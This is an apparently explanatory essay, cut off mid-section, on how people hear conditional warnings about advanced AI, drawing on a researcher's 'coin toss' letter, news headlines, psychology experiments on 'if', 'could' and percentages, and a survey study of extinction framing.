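# How the public receives conditional warnings about advanced AI

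## What a conditional warning says and how it can be misheard

A conditional warning is a statement that a harm will or could follow if some condition holds, such as "The ice will break if you walk on it." Much of what scientists and company heads tell the public about advanced artificial intelligence has this form. They warn that a catastrophe could follow if companies keep building ever more capable systems as they do now. The speaker sometimes leaves the condition for the audience to infer. Such warnings have been prominent since at least May 2023, when researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction that Michigan Public covered in *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023).

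The harm in a conditional warning is usually an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The condition usually concerns the race towards superintelligence or transformative AI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, while transformative AI is a looser term for AI able to change the economy on the scale of an industrial revolution. Listeners may miss the condition and hear that catastrophe is coming. They may also dismiss the warning as science fiction or salesmanship.

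### One warning in its parts

On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November 2026, Nikola Jurkovic published an open letter to his family on X. He works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, and contributed to its assessment *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published six days earlier. The letter's central sentence, quoted in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026), begins with the condition "Absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development". Frontier AI means the most capable systems of the day. Without such a slowdown, Jurkovic considers the probability that humanity will be "destroyed or disempowered" by the end of 2030 "similar to that of a coin toss". "Destroyed or disempowered" is broader than extinction, because people could lose control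 of their future and still be alive. He offered the probability as a personal assessment, and had said before that he sees higher risks than many of his peers.

The remaining part of the warning is the action, and the letter contained two different kinds of request. Strict international rules to slow the race would make the condition false, and pressure on political representatives might too. Keeping two weeks' food and water at home, with some cash in case online banking stops, would not affect the condition, but would prepare a household that expects disruption anyway.

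In the letter, Jurkovic also gave a 5 to 20 per cent chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, either because an AI system has taken over or because something has badly disrupted everyday life. According to Faisal, this estimate is unconditional, concerns a nearer date than the first, and includes harm that need not be permanent. A reader who wants a single number from the letter has to choose between different kinds of probability.

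Two days later, Deccan Chronicle published *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). The headline keeps the date and a vague form of the harm, and it restates the coin toss as a firmer-sounding percentage. It omits the slowdown, so readers can't tell from it that the probability depends on what people do.

### Predictions, scenarios and calls to act

A prediction is a claim that something will happen, or will happen with some probability, all things considered. A conditional warning commits its speaker to less. Edgington (2001), in *Indicative Conditionals*, an encyclopedia entry revised in 2025, defends an account that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. On this account, a person judges "if A, then B" by supposing A alongside everything else they believe and asking how likely B then is. Someone who says "If you press that switch, there will be an explosion"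 asserts an explosion only on the condition that somebody presses it. If nobody does, the speaker has asserted nothing about an explosion, but has still expressed a belief and given the hearer a reason not to press the switch. Philosophers dispute this account, and some hold that a conditional can be true or false even when its condition is not met.

On Edgington's view, a warning can succeed by making its own condition false. If governments slow AI development in 2027 and humanity is thriving in 2031, Jurkovic's sentence about the coin toss will have been neither right nor wrong, but an audience that heard it as an unconditional prediction will think it was wrong.

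Some writers state the condition clearly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed a METR report on how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company Anthropic. He wrote that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might be less than a year away. He then listed reasons it might not happen: governments or the public could stop the laboratories, the laboratories could choose to stop, the estimates could be wrong, or progress could hit a bottleneck. The last two are reasons to be less sure of the forecast, but the first two are decisions somebody could take, so they show readers what they could ask for.

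A scenario describes one course of events, often in detail, and its author need not think it the most likely. Projections work in a similar way. At a 2025 conference, a speaker named Becker showed a chart of how long a task AI systems can complete half the time. One path assumed continued growth, and the other assumed a hypothetical slowdown in computing power. On the slower path, systems reach month-long tasks much later. According to AI Engineer's write-up, the chart illustrates this delay and does not establish that growth in computing power will halve in 2028.

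A call to act may be worded like a warning. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, tells readers that they are "in very deep trouble unless we pull the emergency brakes". The sentence states a condition but gives no probability or date, and its emphasis is on the action to take. Many public statements, including Jurkovic's letter, both warn readers and appeal to them to act.

### A worked example

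Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI development has a 0.6 chance of continuing unimpeded, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2 if it does and 0.02 if it does not. The last two figures are conditional probabilities, meaning that each is the chance of the catastrophe assuming something else is true.

To find the probability that two things both happen, one multiplies the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first. Edgington illustrates the rule with a bag in which 70 per cent of the balls are red and 60 per cent of the red balls have a black spot, so that the chance of drawing a spotted red ball is 42 per cent. Applied to the invented numbers, it gives:

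- development continues and a catastrophe occurs: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- development does not continue and a catastrophe occurs anyway: 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008
- overall probability of a catastrophe: 0.12 + 0.008 = 0.128
- difference that stopping makes: 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18

The overall probability of the harm takes into account the chance that the condition fails, so it changes with the political situation. For example, if a treaty comes to look likely and the chance of unimpeded development drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the overall probability falls too.

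| Quantity | Chance of continuing is 0.6 | Chance of continuing is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if development continues | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Catastrophe, if it does not | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Development continues and catastrophe occurs | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Overall probability of catastrophe | 0.128 | 0.074 |
| Difference that stopping makes | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The overall probability has fallen by about two fifths, though nobody has changed their mind about how dangerous unimpeded development would be. Edgington notes that a conditional probability typically stays the same when only the probability of its condition changes. Two experts who agree entirely about the technology can therefore publish very different overall figures because they disagree about what governments will do. An expert can also halve a published figure and still think unimpeded development would be just as dangerous.

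Elementary logic has another reading of "if", in which the whole sentence is true whenever its condition is false. On that reading, the warning "if development continues, there will be a catastrophe" would have a probability of 0.52 in the first column and 0.76 in the second, so it would become more credible as its condition became less likely. Edgington uses a similar example, about snow and an impassable road, to argue that ordinary speakers do not judge conditionals this way.

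The 0.18 figure matters most for policy. The overall probability includes an estimate of how likely a government is to halt development, which is of little use to a government deciding whether to halt. That government needs to know how much danger a halt would remove, so that it can weigh this against the downsides, such as delayed medical advances.

The same figure is also the hardest to find in public reports, because calculating it requires two conditional probabilities and speakers tend to give only one. Jurkovic's warning is typical. Faisal's report gives the risk without a slowdown but not the risk with one. If the risk with a slowdown were 0.45, the slowdown would reduce the risk by 0.05; if it were 0.05, the reduction would be 0.45. "Coin toss" is compatible with both cases, which call for very different policies.

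The subtraction measures the effect of stopping development only if stopping causes the whole difference. Supposing that development has stopped is different from working out what would happen if somebody stopped it. Zhao, in *Intervention and the Probabilities of Indicative Conditionals*, examines cases in which the natural probability for "if p then q" seems to differ from the probability of q given p, and suggests that such sentences sometimes have a second reading. In the invented example, perhaps development stops only where governments are unusually capable, and those governments would have held the risk to 0.05 even if development had continued. Stopping would then lower the risk only from 0.05 to 0.02, and the governments' capability would account for the rest of the 0.18 difference.

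### Two mishearings, and disagreement

Listeners mistake a conditional warning for a prediction when they miss its condition or its uncertainty. In the worked example, a listener who misses the condition thinks the overall probability is 0.2, when it is 0.128. Speakers mark uncertainty with hedges, words that limit a claim, such as "could", "may" or "unless". A listener who hears "could" as "will" makes a larger error, raising the probability from 0.2 to 1. A related error is the conjunctive reading, in which a listener takes "if A then B" to mean "A and B will both happen". The listener then attributes to the speaker a forecast about what companies will do, which the speaker may not have made.

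Losing the condition does not always distort the probability much. If the chance of unimpeded development were 0.95, the overall probability would be 0.191, which is practically the same as 0.2. But the listener would still have missed that something could be done to reduce the risk.

Three headlines from September 2026 show how small the changes can be. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10 per cent. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) includes "could" and the condition "without proper safeguards" in its summary but not in its headline. McGreevy's (2026) headline, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, also omits "could", while CBS News includes it in *Anthropic researcher says more than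 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. All three headlines give the percentage, so none amounts to a claim that AI will kill everyone. It is also unclear whether "could" was a hedge, because a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone may mean either a chance that AI becomes able to do so or a chance that it does.

People who dismiss a warning as fantasy give it no weight, either because they think the harm is impossible or because they think the speaker is insincere. Matt Parlmer, the founder of a machine-tool firm, expressed the first view in a reply to the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky that CIRSD quotes: "Many things are coming, Skynet is not one of them". Skynet is the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Mladina's *Prazne obljube pogube* (2026) ("Empty promises of doom"), a Slovenian article, expresses the second view. It opens by calling the September warnings recycled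 clichés and denying that technology magnates want a slowdown out of altruism. Coxon had anticipated the charge of insincerity, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026) reports that some people called it a marketing ploy anyway.

These two grounds for dismissal affect belief differently. A listener who thinks the harm impossible assigns a probability of 0 where the speaker assigned 0.2, and a more trustworthy speaker would not change their mind. A listener who takes the warning for advertising keeps their earlier estimate, which may be high.

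Many people who reject a warning have understood its condition and its uncertainty and weighed the claim. Some dispute the conditional probability. In October 2025, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* rejected the case for doom made by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares because no existing architecture showed a capacity for autonomous self-improvement. By November 2026, METR's report, as Mowshowitz summarises it, had found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before, with AI's own research work probably behind most of the acceleration. The objection now looks weaker, but it did give a reason that evidence can test. Others doubt the condition. Becker, for example, suggested that even large companies and states cannot keep raising their spending on computing power indefinitely. Still others accept both the condition and the probability but think the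 remedy would require giving up too much.

The categories overlap. Parlmer ruled out Skynet, then argued that shutting down AI research would deprive sick people of medical breakthroughs, which is a reason based on the harm a shutdown would do. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied to Coxon that he was surprised by such a definite conclusion after six weeks in the job. His remark, which Osterhout reproduces, doesn't imply that the harm is impossible or that Coxon was lying. By the definitions used here, it counts as reasoned doubt, but a weak form, because it concerns how much weight to give the speaker and doesn't address the claim itself.

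### What different kinds of evidence can measure

Five things are easy to confuse in research on how people receive warnings: comprehension (what they take the speaker to have claimed), belief (whether they think it true), concern (how much it worries them), salience (how high the issue ranks among their other concerns) and policy support. A person can understand a warning, believe it and worry about it, yet still rank it below everyday concerns such as rent. Laboratory studies of language and reasoning are the best source on comprehension. Survey experiments show randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers, so they can isolate how framing (what a message stresses, such as extinction, jobs or children) affects belief, concern or policy support. Opinion polls measure levels of belief, concern, salience and support, but reveal little about which message produced them. Media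 analyses show what coverage audiences were exposed to, which may differ from what they understood. Public episodes show how people who chose to speak up reacted, but those people are rarely a representative sample of everyone who heard the warning.

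## Laboratory studies of how people read "if", "could" and percentages

Psychologists can test what people take "if" to mean by asking how probable a conditional sentence is, in a setting where each meaning gives a different number. Evans, Handley and Over (2003), in *Conditionals and Conditional Probability*, told participants how many cards of each kind a pack contained. They then asked how likely a conditional sentence about a card from the pack was to be true, for example that a card has a circle on it if it is yellow. In *The probability of conditionals*, a review of such experiments, López-Astorga, Ragni and Johnson-Laird (2021) reproduce one of the packs, which had 37 cards:

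| | Circle | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1 | 4 |
| Red | 16 | 16 |

The probability of the sentence depends on what "if" means:

- If the sentence expresses a conditional probability, only the five yellow cards matter. One of them has a circle, so the answer is 1/5, or 0.20.
- On the conjunctive reading, the sentence claims that the card is yellow and has a circle. That is true of one card in 37, so the answer is about 0.03.
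- On the reading used in elementary logic, only a yellow diamond would make the sentence false. The other 33 cards make it true, so the answer is 33/37, or about 0.89.

Evans and colleagues rejected the reading from elementary logic after three experiments. Half of the participants answered with the conditional probability, and most of the rest answered with the conjunctive probability. People also tended to rate the sentence as less probable when yellow cards were rarer. Rarity lowers the conjunctive probability, but it should make no difference to someone thinking only about the yellow cards.

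Someone who reads a warning conjunctively thinks the speaker has claimed more than they did, and so has more reason to disbelieve it. In the worked AI example above, the conjunctive reading gives a probability of 0.12, while the conditional probability is 0.2. This listener might accuse the speaker of predicting doom, and would find the warning less credible when a treaty looked likely.

### Who gives the conjunctive answer

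The share of conjunctive answers varies widely with the task. López-Astorga and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Girotto and Johnson-Laird in which Paolo draws two cards at random from a 3, a 6 and an 8. Participants considered the statement "If Paolo has the 8 then he has the 3." Two of the three possible pairs include the 8, and one of those two includes the 3, so the conditional probability is 1/2. The conjunctive probability, that Paolo has both the 8 and the 3, is 1/3. Half of the participants gave the conjunctive answer and 42 per cent gave the conditional one. In 2011, Fugard and colleagues repeatedly asked people about throws of a die. At first only about 40 per cent of answers matched the conditional probability, and most were conjunctive. By the end about 80 per cent matched it. People also gave the conjunctive answers faster.

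People may give the conjunctive answer because it takes less work. They only have to count the yellow circles and divide by the size of the pack, whereas the conditional answer requires them to set the red cards aside first. Differences between people fit this explanation. In *Thinking about conditionals*, Evans, Handley and colleagues (2007) gave 120 people an intelligence test and three reasoning tasks, and those who answered with conditional probabilities scored higher on the intelligence test. Young children often treat "if p then q" as "p and q", but do so less as they grow older, according to the summary of developmental research in *People Like Logical Truth*.

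Some people arrive at the conjunctive number by a more sophisticated route. Nakamura, Shao and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Conditionals in the East*, showed 175 Chinese and 197 Japanese students seven chips: three black squares, one white square, two black circles and one white circle. Some of the students judged the sentence "If the chip is square, then it is black", while others judged a bet in the same words. The researchers compared their answers with those from an earlier French study. For the plain sentence, the percentages giving each answer were:

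| Answer | French | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4, the conditional probability | 69 | 51 | 62 |
| 3/7, from counting black squares among all chips | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| 3/7, from multiplying in the chance of a square | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| 6/7, the reading from elementary logic | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 15 | 27 | 11 |

The people who multiplied took the chance that the chip was square (4/7) and multiplied it by the chance that a square chip was black (3/4). They had understood the conditional, but they lowered their answer because the chip might not be square. Someone told that there is a 20 per cent chance of AI catastrophe if companies carry on could likewise give a lower figure because the companies might stop. A low answer to a conditional question therefore doesn't prove that the person missed the condition.

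Nakamura and colleagues also asked participants to judge the sentence when the chip was round, so that the condition failed. When participants could choose "true", "false" or "neither", between 52 and 63 per cent in each country chose "neither" for both colours of round chip, and between 13 and 28 per cent chose "false" both times. When they could choose only "true" or "false", between 43 and 48 per cent chose "false" both times. If somebody has prevented a warning's condition and an interviewer asks only whether the warning was right or wrong, many people may call it wrong who would have chosen "neither" if offered it.

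### Two theories of "if"

Psychologists disagree about why conjunctive answers occur. In *Human Reasoning*, Over and Evans (2024) defend the view that an ordinary "if" expresses a conditional probability. They hold that listeners work out this probability as Ramsey proposed, by supposing that the condition holds. Supporters of this view tend to treat the conjunctive answer as a shortcut people take when counting unfamiliar objects.

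López-Astorga and colleagues defend the theory of mental models, which holds that people understand a sentence by representing the possibilities it allows. Given "If it is raining, then it is hot", people intuitively build one explicit model, in which it is raining and hot, and add an empty placeholder for the cases in which it isn't raining. They can fill in the rest by deliberating. People who rely on intuition alone consider only the "raining and hot" case, so they give the conjunctive probability. If they also compare it with "raining and not hot", they arrive at the conditional probability. The theory thus predicts that conjunctive answers will come faster, as they did with the dice.

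The main disagreement is whether the conjunctive answer shows what "if" first brings to mind or only how people cope with a difficult calculation. Both sides can explain why that answer becomes less common with practice. López-Astorga and colleagues argue that people who move towards the conditional probability during an experiment must be learning that interpretation there, whereas they already knew what "if" meant when they arrived. A defender of the conditional-probability view can reply that participants are learning to do the calculation.

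Sentences about the real world are a better test because they involve no counting, and the evidence from them favours the conditional-probability view. According to Nakamura and colleagues, people do not give conjunctive answers for everyday conditionals such as "If global warming continues, then Hamburg will be flooded". A warning about what will follow if AI development continues has a similar form. In *The probability of causal conditionals*, Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2007) ran three experiments on causal claims and also found support for conditional probability. One of their sentences was about whether sales of Adidas football boots would rise if more stars wore them. López-Astorga and colleagues, who favour the rival theory, accept that these experiments gave no reliable sign of a group who answer conjunctively.

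A smaller experiment shows how hard it can be to separate the two readings. Singmann, Klauer and Over (2014), in *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model*, asked 30 people about sentences such as "If Greece leaves the Euro then Italy will too". The average estimate was 0.61 for the conditional, 0.60 for the conditional probability and 0.54 for both events happening (the conjunction). When they put the estimates into one statistical model, only the conditional probability predicted how people had rated the sentence. López-Astorga and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people's ratings were closer to the conjunction on an average of 1.1 out of three trials. But the average estimates for the conditional probability and the conjunction differ by only 0.06, so a slightly careless answer based on the conditional probability will often be closer to the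 conjunction. The statistical model is more convincing, though 30 people is a small sample.

The conjunctive reading is therefore probably much rarer for real-world warnings than for statements about packs of cards. People's tendency to think about one hypothetical possibility at a time, for which Over and Evans describe considerable evidence, may matter more. In the experiment by Singmann and colleagues, the chance that Italy would leave the euro if Greece stayed had no detectable effect on how people rated the conditional. People warned of a harm that may occur if AI development continues may likewise not ask how likely that harm is if development stops. As the previous section explained, they need both probabilities to judge what stopping would achieve.

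Over and Evans point out that people sometimes hear "if" as "if and only if". For example, people told that a daughter will become a millionaire if she inherits all the money may infer that a daughter who has become a millionaire must have inherited it. A listener who hears a warning about continued AI development this way, perhaps without noticing, will conclude that stopping development would remove the danger entirely, which the speaker may not believe.

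In one well-established exception to the conditional-probability account, people rate a sentence such as "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" as less probable than the account predicts, because its two halves seem unrelated. Theorists dispute whether such a sentence is untrue or merely odd. A person who doesn't see how a better chatbot could lead to human extinction may react similarly to an AI warning, and explaining how it could might then help more than changing the stated probability.

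### Estimates that cannot all be true

People who understand a conditional may still attach inconsistent numbers to its parts. Suppose someone puts the chance that a condition will hold at 0.8, and the chance of a harm if the condition holds at 0.9. The overall chance of the harm must then be at least 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), so if they put it at 0.5, their three estimates cannot all be right.

Khemlani and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in a 2015 study that López-Astorga and colleagues summarise. Forty-three participants answered questions on 16 topics, such as the chance of a substantial fall in terrorist activity over ten years, assuming that terrorists use a nuclear weapon in that time. Their estimates were inconsistent on almost a quarter of trials, and all but one participant made the mistake at least once. On 63 per cent of trials, their estimate for the event given the condition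 differed only slightly from their estimate for the event alone. They seem to have started from how likely they already thought the event was and treated the condition as one more piece of evidence.

Another experiment produced much larger inconsistencies. In 2019, Byrne and Johnson-Laird gave people everyday conditionals and asked how probable it was that each was true together with each of four possibilities: both parts of the sentence hold, neither holds, only the second holds, or only the first holds. Exactly one of the four must be the case, so the estimates should add up to no more than 100 per cent. The averages were 80, 64, 35 and 28 per cent, a total of 207. When the researchers told another group that their answers had to add up to 100, the excess disappeared, but the four possibilities stayed in the same order.

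López-Astorga and colleagues take the excess as support for mental models, since people seem to make a new intuitive guess for each question. But the question is peculiar, because if a conditional is neither true nor false when its condition fails, as one view holds, nobody can say how probable it is that "if A then C" is true and A is false. Some participants may instead have rated whether the two statements were compatible.

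People judge the probability of an outcome more consistently when they can see the conditional and its condition together. Singmann and colleagues showed participants both statements, along with the probabilities they had just assigned to each, and asked how probable the outcome was. Participants' answers were consistent with their earlier ones 87 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent expected from random answers. A news report that gave both the conditional probability and the probability of the condition might therefore help readers work out the overall probability, although these experiments did not use news reports.

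### How speakers and listeners use "can" and "possible"

Many AI warnings, conditional or not, contain "could" or "may". Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, studied how people use two related words, "can" and "will". In four experiments, they showed participants how a product feature varied and asked them to write natural sentences about it. Given laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery will last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it can last 3.5. Participants used "can" for the top of the range, whether the outcome was good or bad.

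A fifth experiment tested what the words convey. Participants understood "can" to mean that an outcome was possible, but they also took the outcome to be probable. Since speakers reserve "can" for extreme outcomes, which are usually rare, listeners are likely to overestimate how probable those outcomes are. Participants sometimes took "will" to mean that an outcome was certain, but more often only that it was probable. A listener who hears "could" as "will" may therefore be making a smaller error than if "will" always meant certainty.

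People use "possible" much as they use "can". Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, review experiments in which people used "possible" for outcomes with a 5 to 10 per cent chance, although listeners typically take the word to mean about 50 per cent. In a climate study, participants saw a range of projections and chose a sea-level rise of 45 centimetres, which had a 10 per cent frequency, as a "possible" outcome. The same participants later put its chance at 50 per cent. Researchers have found this tendency to use "possible" for extreme outcomes in British, American and Norwegian samples, with graphs, tables and text, and among people with both strong and weak number skills.

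Juanchich and colleagues then ran eight experiments of their own to test how general these effects are. In the first, 114 British residents completed the sentence "It is … that the battery in a Comfor computer will last for … hours", choosing both the expression of probability and the number of hours. Without "possible" or "can" to prompt them, most people predicted an outcome in the middle of the range, and only 15 per cent of predictions were extreme. So the preference for extremes comes from particular words rather than prediction in general. But people still overestimated how likely their chosen outcome was.

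Participants may have taken the predictions to mean "at least" or "at most" that many hours, which would have justified a higher estimate. Juanchich and colleagues tested this and found that only a minority read them that way, and that those who did gave no higher estimates than the others. People also judged predictions of middle outcomes more useful and predictions of extreme ones more interesting. If journalists and editors also find extreme predictions more interesting, they have a reason to choose the most extreme "could" in a long interview for the headline.

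Listeners may also judge an outcome to be more likely than the speaker says because they suspect the speaker is being tactful. The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes how doctors may say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement. A listener who assumes that an AI researcher is softening bad news in the same way may overestimate how likely the researcher thinks the outcome is.

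People may think an outcome is fairly probable without reacting strongly to it. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* (Filkukova and Teigen, 2012) reports five experiments on claims about products such as cosmetics and drugs. Participants thought that negative side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than the intended benefits, but they found warnings with "can" less discouraging than statements giving the risk as a number. The head of an AI laboratory who replaces "could" with a percentage may therefore lower the audience's estimate of the danger and still make them take it more seriously.

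### How people hear percentages

People disagree about what probability words mean, a problem that numbers avoid. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies in which people translated such words into numbers. The average was 10 per cent for "rare" and 84 per cent for "very likely", but interpretations varied widely within and between studies. Teigen cites a study in which translations of "not certain" ranged from 5 to 70 per cent. Official definitions help only partly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 per cent, but its reports repeatedly use "can" and "could", which it has not defined.

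Words also direct attention more strongly than numbers do. Teigen describes an experiment about a patient considering a controversial treatment for migraine. When participants read that there was "some possibility" that it would help, nearly all advised her to try it. When they read that this was "quite uncertain", only a third did, although both phrases suggest a probability of about 30 to 35 per cent. Of those who saw only a number, 58 per cent recommended the treatment. "Possibility" makes people think of reasons why an event will happen, and "uncertain" makes them think of reasons why it won't.

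A percentage, even a low one, mostly leads people to think about why the event might happen. People asked to complete sentences of the form "The team has a 30% chance of success, because …" gave reasons for success about half the time. When the outcome was undesirable, most people gave reasons why it would happen even at percentages below 30%. This suggests that "a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone" will lead people to think about how AI might do so. "It is unlikely that AI will kill everyone" fits the same probability on the climate panel's scale, but would lead them to think about why it might not.

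Teigen notes that a health authority recommended that doctors call any risk above 1 per cent "high", but students and even doctors thought that a "high risk" meant 40 to 50 per cent and a "low risk" 5 to 10 per cent. By that everyday standard, a 10 per cent risk of human extinction is low, while an engineer or a doctor who follows the official scale would call it very high. The label can matter even when people know the number. In one study, participants viewed complications affecting 2 patients in 1,000 more negatively when the text called them high risks than when it called them low risks.

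Speakers can combine words and percentages, but the order affects how people interpret them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises experiments by Jenkins and colleagues on the phrases "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)". When "unlikely" stood alone or came first, people tended to apply the phrase to outcomes at or beyond the very end of the range, which had hardly ever or never occurred. When the number came first, their answers fell about evenly on both sides of the correct one. The researchers concluded that people give most weight to whichever part they read first.

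Numbers also affect how credible a speaker seems. According to Teigen, people often take a number as a sign that the speaker has measured or calculated something, and trust it more than a word. But they can distrust precision about matters they think nobody can predict. He cites studies in which people trusted weather forecasts and climate projections less when they gave a single figure instead of a range. A single figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe could provoke the same distrust, since there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

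### Expectations for AI warnings

These studies suggest the hypothesis that "if" will cause less trouble than "could". Most adults who read a full sentence such as "If companies go on unimpeded, there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe" should grasp that the probability depends on the condition. They are more likely to miss the condition because a headline omits it than because they misread "if", though hurried or inattentive readers may adopt the conjunctive reading. "Could" should inflate people's estimates of the risk more. If a researcher means a 5 or 10 per cent chance but says only that AI "could" end humanity, some listeners may think the chance is closer to 50 per cent.

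That effect should be weaker among people who already have a firm view. If people judge a conditional by starting from their existing belief in the outcome and adjusting it slightly, someone who thinks extinction by AI is impossible will still put its probability near zero, whatever condition the speaker adds. The laboratory studies were poorly suited to detecting this, because few people hold strong opinions about yellow cards, batteries or jeans. Participants also had no reason to suspect that the person describing the cards had a commercial interest in them.

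No experiment described here used a sentence about AI. Each conditional stated its condition, whereas speakers on AI often leave the audience to infer it. The research on "can" and "possible" mostly concerns quantities with a known spread, such as hours of battery life. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so it resembles the top of a range only if listeners think of AI's effects as running from mild to catastrophic. Participants also read short sentences and gave numerical answers, which few people do when they come across a warning in the news.

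In a direct test, researchers would show randomly chosen readers versions of the same AI warning, with or without its condition, and with "could", "will" or a percentage. They would ask readers what the speaker had claimed, then whether they believed it. Without the first question, researchers could not tell readers who misread the warning from those who understood it and disagreed.

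## Survey experiments on how AI risk is framed

Since 2022, researchers have shown randomly chosen groups of people different texts about AI. Some texts warned of extinction, while others covered jobs, biased algorithms or the technology's benefits. Few of the researchers were studying how readers understand conditional warnings. Several wanted to settle a dispute among people worried about AI over whether talk of extinction helps or hinders their cause.

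### The distraction objection

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay replying to them, also quotes their view that fearmongering about existential risks is "not constructive". Their objection assumes that attention is limited, so discussing extinction leaves less of it for the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation.

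Critics disagree about whose attention warnings of existential risk divert. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes another argument, that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. It questions the first step, because the arrival of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry. An experiment on ordinary readers can test whether warnings of extinction make them care less about present harms, but it can't settle either of these arguments.

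### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran that test on 10,800 people from the online panel Prolific. Their first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

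Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone or political slant.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used three questions:

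- Capability: how likely is it that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem?
- Likelihood: how likely is the outcome within the next ten years?
- Impact: how significant would the outcome be if it occurred?

The first experiment included only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi added the others because they realised that respondents might be mixing likelihood and impact in their answers. The capability question also combines "will" and "can", so somebody who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe but probably won't has no clear way to answer.

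The table shows the estimated effect of the existential headlines, in points on each scale. A P-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will fall below 0.05 by chance, so they also calculated stricter, adjusted P-values.

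| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
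| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7 per cent of its range. On the ten-point scale, the increase was about half as large in proportion and was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also tended to rise, which is the opposite of what the distraction objection predicts. Perhaps any alarming story about AI makes it seem more powerful in general.

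In the second experiment, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points. This could be cited as evidence of distraction, though it narrowly missed the conventional threshold for significance after adjustment. The third experiment found a small rise. Its P-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so the result is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points, but hardly with one of 0.42. The plain average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points. Participants in the second experiment rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them, and only the second included Britons. A slight distraction effect remains possible in some settings, but a large one looks unlikely.

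In the third experiment, participants rated existential outcomes as clearly less likely than immediate harms, but rated the two about equally for impact. The impact question asked them to suppose that the outcome had occurred, so doubts about its likelihood shouldn't have lowered their ratings. The similar impact ratings are strange if participants were picturing the end of humanity, which ought to be worse than an immediate harm such as biased hiring software. They may have had a milder catastrophe in mind, or rated everything serious near the top of the scale.

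### How much of the objection survives

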